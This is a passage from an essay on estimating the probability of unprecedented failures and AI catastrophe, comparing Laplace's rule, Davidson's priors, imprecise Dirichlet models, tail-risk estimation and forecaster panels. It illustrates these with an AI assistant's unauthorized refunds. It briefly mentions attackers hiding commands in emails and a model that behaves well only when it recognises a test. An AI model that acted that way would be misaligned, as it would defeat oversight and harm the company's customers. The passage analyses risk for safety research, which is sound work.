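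Near misses are precursors that came close to catastrophe. They provide more information than a clean record, but someone still has to judge how close each one came. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. The scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who knew about the same crises, held that the probability had always been very low. If there were ten near misses, the chance of war was about 40% if each had a 5% chance of escalating, but about 5% if each had a 0.5% chance.

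Smaller disasters can help in a similar way if their sizes follow a regular pattern. Insurers can estimate the cost of a rare flood from many ordinary ones. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from recorded AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people. He found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed anyone, and probably fewer than ten, so he calls any fit to them tenuous. One result was impossible, because the chance for a single year came out higher than the chance for all AI companies since 1982 combined. A new technology may also be dangerous before it has had time to cause many small accidents.

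A good enough causal model makes past cases unnecessary. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds their technical argument against this possibility convincing because it rests on well-established physical principles. It also discusses a probability of three in a million attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, and says it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. So the physics justified great confidence that the reaction wouldn't happen, but not that specific number. However, the physicists' report, which Bostrom quotes, called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

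Causal knowledge can also turn a short record into a long one. When people worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth or the universe, physicists compared the planned collisions with natural ones, which have been happening for billions of years. They concluded that natural collisions were considerably more likely to have already caused the worst of these disasters than a collider was to cause one. The comparison works because the same physics governs both kinds of collision. A superhuman AI system has no natural counterpart whose past behaviour we could add to the record.

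No one has equations for how such a system would affect the world either. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* notes that extinction risk tends to arise where complex social, environmental and economic systems interact, and that these are hard to model. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also describes the uncertainty as deep, because extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened.

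On a smaller scale, mechanisms can limit the severity of failures that nobody has imagined. If the company's payment system rejects any refund above £500, and the assistant can't change that system, then no single refund can cost more than £500, even if the trick behind it is new. The staff can know this without a taxonomy or a count of singletons, but they need to test the cap and remember that 1,000 refunds of £500 would cost £500,000.

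## Do other methods ground the credence better?

A cap on refunds limits the damage from a failure nobody has imagined, but it doesn't give the probability of one. Besides counting, forecasters who have no example in the record can take a starting figure from comparable projects, give a range instead of a single number, examine the AI model's internals, or ask people. Each method has to pass the same three tests as counting: it must be coherent, have a track record, and give similar results under different defensible choices.

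### A better starting figure

Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance that the forecast event happens in the first year. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, this is why the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaces the 50% with a figure based on reference classes. He was forecasting AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

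His method has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the number of "virtual successes" (which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that chance as failures accumulate), the date when the count begins, and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson mostly keeps v at 1 but prefers an N of about 300. When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). He counts 64 years of failure from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, to 2020. That gives 16/379, or about 4%, for AGI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives 16/81, or 20%.

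The figure of 1/300 draws on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
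| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

The limit of 1/100 is a check on coherence. If a forecaster applied the same reasoning to every ambitious technology with a high enough starting figure, the forecasts would add up to more transformative inventions per decade than anyone expects.

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. With his central starting figure, the 4% becomes 8% if he counts researcher-years instead of calendar years, and 15% if he counts growth in computing power. He averages over several versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrives at about 8%. Other choices he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

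The same formula can make the start date matter much less in forecasting an AI catastrophe. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years. Only the first row has a standard justification. The starting figures in the other rows are illustrations, because Davidson's reference classes are about building AGI.

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1950 | Counting from 2022 |
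|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 11.5% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 7.4% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.32% | 0.33% |

If we start by assuming that a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, a few decades without one hardly change our estimate, so it matters little when we start counting. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the starting probability. Lowering it from 1/50 to 1/3,000 divides the forecast by 23 if we count from 1950 and by 48 if we count from 2022. Davidson could at least base a starting probability for AGI on scientific projects that succeeded, but the candidate comparisons for catastrophe are harmless inventions that once looked threatening. Freitas-Groff counted those in three ways and got results that differed by a factor of about 12.

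Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 yet, but there is already some reason for concern because the framework uses no evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. With a starting figure of 1/300, another five years without AGI would lower the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, whatever the systems achieve in those years. METR's time horizon grew about ninetyfold between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the formula doesn't include that growth. Davidson lists this omission among the framework's weaknesses. In 2021 he thought it made the near-term forecasts too high, but it may now make them too low.

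### Removing the unit of time

Laplace's rule has a smaller defect that is easier to repair. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, it gives 48%, and as the trials become shorter the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After S events in a fixed period of length T, the chance of no events in a further period t is

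(1 + t/T)^−(S+1).

They assume that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and start from a prior proportional to 1/λ, which has the same form whether we measure the rate per day or per century. When there have been no events, this prior implies, absurdly, that none will ever occur. They therefore add one virtual event, which is the 1 in the exponent. The chance of at least one event after a record with no events is then t/(T + t).

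For an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, this formula gives 11.6% if we count from 1950 and 71% if we count from 2022. The unit of time no longer affects the result, but it had little effect before, and the gap between the two estimates remains. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does particularly badly when the record is short and there was already reason to expect a long wait, which is a reason to be cautious about the 71% estimate.

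The formula works better when events have already happened. Sevilla and Erdil use it to forecast whether Chile will have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and 2030. They get 62% from the three most recent such earthquakes, compared with 76% from Laplace's rule calculated in months. They get 56% from the 14 most recent, compared with about 60% from Laplace's rule calculated in years. The two methods differ less with 14 earthquakes than with three. With no earthquakes, the estimate would have depended mostly on the virtual event.

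### A range that ignores the list of kinds

Both methods give a single number. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, instead gives a lower and an upper probability. His example is a closed bag of marbles whose colours nobody knows. He argues that conclusions about the next marble shouldn't depend on how we list the possible colours, which is what the staff who disagree about the refund reports would like.

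His imprecise Dirichlet model starts with an imaginary stock of evidence, equal in weight to s draws, divided among the possible kinds. Suppose a share t of it goes to kinds that the log doesn't contain. After n reports, none of them of those kinds, the probability that the next report will be of a new kind is

(0 + s·t)/(n + s).

An ordinary Bayesian has to choose t. Walley allows every value between 0 and 1, so the probability ranges from 0 to s/(n + s). In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) explains that if s is close to zero, the estimates follow the observed frequencies almost completely, even after one draw. If s is very large, the range stays close to 0–100% despite the data. Walley suggests setting s to 1 or 2, which for the log gives a range of 0% to 0.5% or 0% to 1%.

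The Good–Turing estimate of 10% is far outside both ranges. The upper end of Walley's range is the θ rule with θ = s. With s = 1, this gives De Morgan's 0.5%, which fits the log's 60 kinds badly. Setting s to 2 hardly helps. Raising s to about 22 would bring the 10% within the range, but the staff would be choosing s to suit the number of kinds they had counted, so the answer would depend on their taxonomy after all.

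Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, give up Walley's invariance so they can use the number of kinds. They picture a wheel with an arrow that is equally likely to stop anywhere. Each kind occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. The 200 reports are lines that cut the wheel into 200 slices, and the next report is equally likely to fall in any slice.

Lines for the same kind must be next to each other, because each kind has only one segment. The segment of a kind with seven reports must therefore include the six slices between its lines. Across the whole log, the segments of known kinds must include 200 − 60 = 140 slices. Each of the other 60 slices lies between lines for two different kinds. These slices could belong entirely to the known kinds on either side, or almost entirely to unseen kinds. The chance of a new kind is therefore between 0 and 60/200 (30%).

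| Taxonomy of the 200 reports | Kinds | Good–Turing | Walley, s = 1 | Coolen and Augustin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind for everything | 1 | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Each singleton merged into a kind seen seven times | 40 | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–20% |
| The staff's own | 60 | 10% | 0–0.5% | 0–30% |
| Each kind seen twice split in two | 80 | 30% | 0–0.5% | 0–40% |
| Every report its own kind | 200 | 100% | 0–0.5% | 0–100% |

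Walley's column is perfectly stable, but the last row shows the drawback. A company whose assistant had failed in 200 different ways in 200 reports would still have to conclude that the next report was at least 99.5% likely to repeat one of those failures.

Coolen and Augustin's range always contains the Good–Turing estimate, since there can't be more singletons than kinds. It also distinguishes the chance of one particular new failure from the chance of any new kind, which Walley's model treats alike. The chance of a particular new failure, such as a forged signature, is at most one slice, or 0.5%. Each further failure that the staff name adds up to another 0.5%, until the total reaches the 30% for all new kinds together. But the range doesn't depend on how the reports are spread among the kinds. The variant of the log with 60 kinds and no singletons also gets 0–30%, although a lack of singletons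 is good evidence that little is missing.

Both methods are coherent, meaning that ordinary probabilities can fit inside their ranges without contradiction. Coolen and Augustin later extended theirs in *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories* (2007) so that answers at different levels of detail also agree. Both methods always give a new kind a lower probability of zero, however many new kinds have turned up. Coolen and Augustin even give a lower probability of zero to a kind that has appeared only once, because they argue that any positive figure would imply a judgement about how many kinds there are.

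Such caution is reasonable, but it leaves the company with little to act on. In the earlier example, preparing for an unfamiliar failure is worthwhile only if the chance of one is above 20%. Under Walley's range, the company shouldn't prepare, but that range relies on a limit that evidence in the log has already discredited. Coolen and Augustin's range includes 20%, so the company can't use it to decide whether to prepare.

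### When a new possibility comes to mind

Suppose an employee thinks of forged signatures for the first time, before any report mentions them. The staff must give the idea some credence, which they have to take from the possibilities they had already considered. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism, under which the credences in the old possibilities keep the same ratios to each other. Smithson (2022), in *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, illustrates it with a virus. If strains A and B account for 40% and 60% of cases, and a new strain C turns out to account for half, A and B should fall to 20% and 30%.

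The θ rule already works this way. A kind with seven reports is seven times as probable as a kind with one, and that ratio stays the same when a new kind appears, because the new kind changes only the denominator that the two probabilities share.

But the ratios should sometimes change. Smithson points out that infection with C might protect people against B more than against A, which would raise A's share relative to B's. A defender could reply that this is a discovery about immunity, and that awareness of C alone would not have changed the ratio. In practice, becoming aware of a possibility is hard to separate from learning about it. Suppose the staff attribute the unauthorized refunds to vague instructions with 60% credence and to training that rewarded pleasing customers with 40%. They suspect the instructions because the refunds all occurred in conversations that began with an email.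 Then somebody suggests that attackers are hiding commands in emails. The new idea explains the same clue, so it should take most of its credence from vague instructions and little from training. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have used other counterexamples to argue that rationality does not generally require keeping the ratios fixed.

Even where the rule is right, it applies only to the old possibilities. The probabilities of A and B would keep the same ratio whether strain C had a probability of 1% or 50%.

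An older proposal is to reserve some credence in advance for "everything else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The company might give 90% to its 60 known kinds and 10% to the catch-all. Suppose the staff then think of ten new failures and give each one 1% when it comes up. If each 1% comes out of the catch-all, the catch-all is empty after the tenth. If each 1% comes proportionally from every hypothesis, the catch-all still has about 9%. Both procedures are coherent, and both preserve the ratios among the known kinds. The choice between them depends on whether thinking of ten failures leaves fewer to think of, which is a fact about AI assistants that logic can't settle.

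The catch-all also makes it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose the staff notice something odd that would have a 1% chance of occurring if one of the known faults were responsible. To apply Bayes' rule, they also need the probability of the oddity under the catch-all. If that probability is also 1%, the catch-all stays at 10%, but if it is 50%, the catch-all rises to 85%. Nobody can work out which figure is right, because "everything else" doesn't describe a mechanism. Counting has an advantage over this approach, since f1/n at least estimates the size of the catch-all from data.

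### Rare behaviour in one model

Sometimes a harmful event is so rare that no test has produced it, but researchers can measure milder signs of it. Researchers at Anthropic published a method that uses such signs in 2025. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so they can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer even when every answer they sample is harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the far larger number of prompts that a model receives in public use.

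The forecast depends on which curve is used to extrapolate, and different curves can fit the same data. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-ten-million chance. If every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the highest chance by 100, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If every tenfold increase instead multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the chance by 7/9, as in the step from −9 to −7, the figure is about 1 in 17,000. Unlike the forecasts for 2036, this forecast is easy to check, because the researchers can run the other 99,000 prompts.

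The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses catastrophes that nobody could find by running prompts. Its method requires a model M, an input distribution D, and a detector C that flags catastrophic outputs. The goal is to estimate the probability that C flags M's output for an input drawn from D.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The method describes the inputs with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and approximates how each layer changes that distribution. It treats the detector as a few more layers, so it can estimate the probability that the detector flags an input without first finding a catastrophic one.

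The approximation can fail badly. In the Center's example, the detector flags an output only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. If a separate feature inside the model causes each of these, and each feature is active for one input in 100, multiplying the chances gives 10^−40. But if one input in a million activates all 20 features together, perhaps because a user asked for exactly that, the true chance is at least 10^−6 and the estimate is too low by at least 34 orders of magnitude.

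These methods also have a limited track record. In the Center's experiments, they had not beaten importance sampling, which samples suspicious inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The Center doesn't know how to build a detector that would catch most catastrophes and still let a useful model through.

If the method could be made to work, it would help with two problems that counting can't solve. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would probably still mistake one for real use occasionally, and the estimate might reveal a chance of misbehaviour too small for any number of tests to show. The detector also only needs to recognise the outcome, not how the model produced it. If the company's detector flags every refund above £500, the estimate covers even unforeseen tricks that end in such a refund. It doesn't cover harms that the detector misses, inputs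 that D leaves out, or next year's model.

### Asking people

People can use knowledge that no formula contains, but Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, reviews evidence that they tend to underestimate the probability of undiscovered alternatives. Their answers also depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. For example, a person with no weather forecast might lean towards 1/2 if asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week, and towards 1/7 if asked which day will be the hottest. Smithson notes that this happens even when people give lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number.

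Smithson and Shou (2021), in *How Big Is (Sample) Space?*, tested whether people could estimate the number of unseen kinds from a sample. In one task, a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags and releases them, then catches another 100, of which ten have tags. The standard estimate is 100 × 100/10 = 1,000 fish, by the same reasoning as for two teams of testers and their overlap. Some participants had a version about species of fish. According to a poster on the experiments, 38% of the 393 participants in one study answered 190, the number of different fish caught, and 24% answered 1,000.

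In another task, people saw 20 marbles from a large bag and estimated how many of the next 100 would be of new colours. Smithson reports that 59% gave a higher estimate after seeing 15 colours than after seeing four, while 38% did the opposite. The Good–Turing estimate is also higher after 15 colours. Fifteen colours among 20 marbles must include between 10 and 14 singletons, which gives an estimate of 50% to 70%, while four colours can include at most three, which gives no more than 15%. However, the effect disappeared in a second study.

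With cars instead of marbles, the pattern reversed, and 67% expected fewer new colours after seeing 15. This was probably sensible, because they knew roughly how many colours cars come in, so 15 colours meant that few were left. Good–Turing can't use that knowledge. An engineer who knows that the assistant can take only 12 kinds of action might be right to reject the formula's estimate for the same reason.

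It is harder to tell when such knowledge is good enough. Smithson and Shou also asked people how many English words end in "ak". Those who had seen examples ending in "eak" gave larger estimates than those who hadn't, apparently because the examples helped them remember more words. A safety team that has just read about refund failures may likewise imagine more of them easily but struggle to imagine anything else. People also expected more new shapes when a sample contained more distinct ones, and the effect was stronger when the sample mixed polygons with animals.

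Panels of forecasters can at least build a track record, because their questions have deadlines and answers. On AI, part of that record is discouraging. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well the best model would do a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters knew exactly which test would be used, but they expected a score of about 13% and the actual score was about 50%.

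A panel can estimate the chance that an assistant will forge a signature by next June, but it also can't be asked about a failure that nobody has named. The closest alternative is to publish the list of 60 kinds and ask how likely a judge is to find that report 201 fits none of them. The forecasters could then combine f1/n with what they know about the next upgrade or a new tool for attackers. If the company repeated the question for 100 reports, it could test whether the forecasts were more accurate than f1/n.
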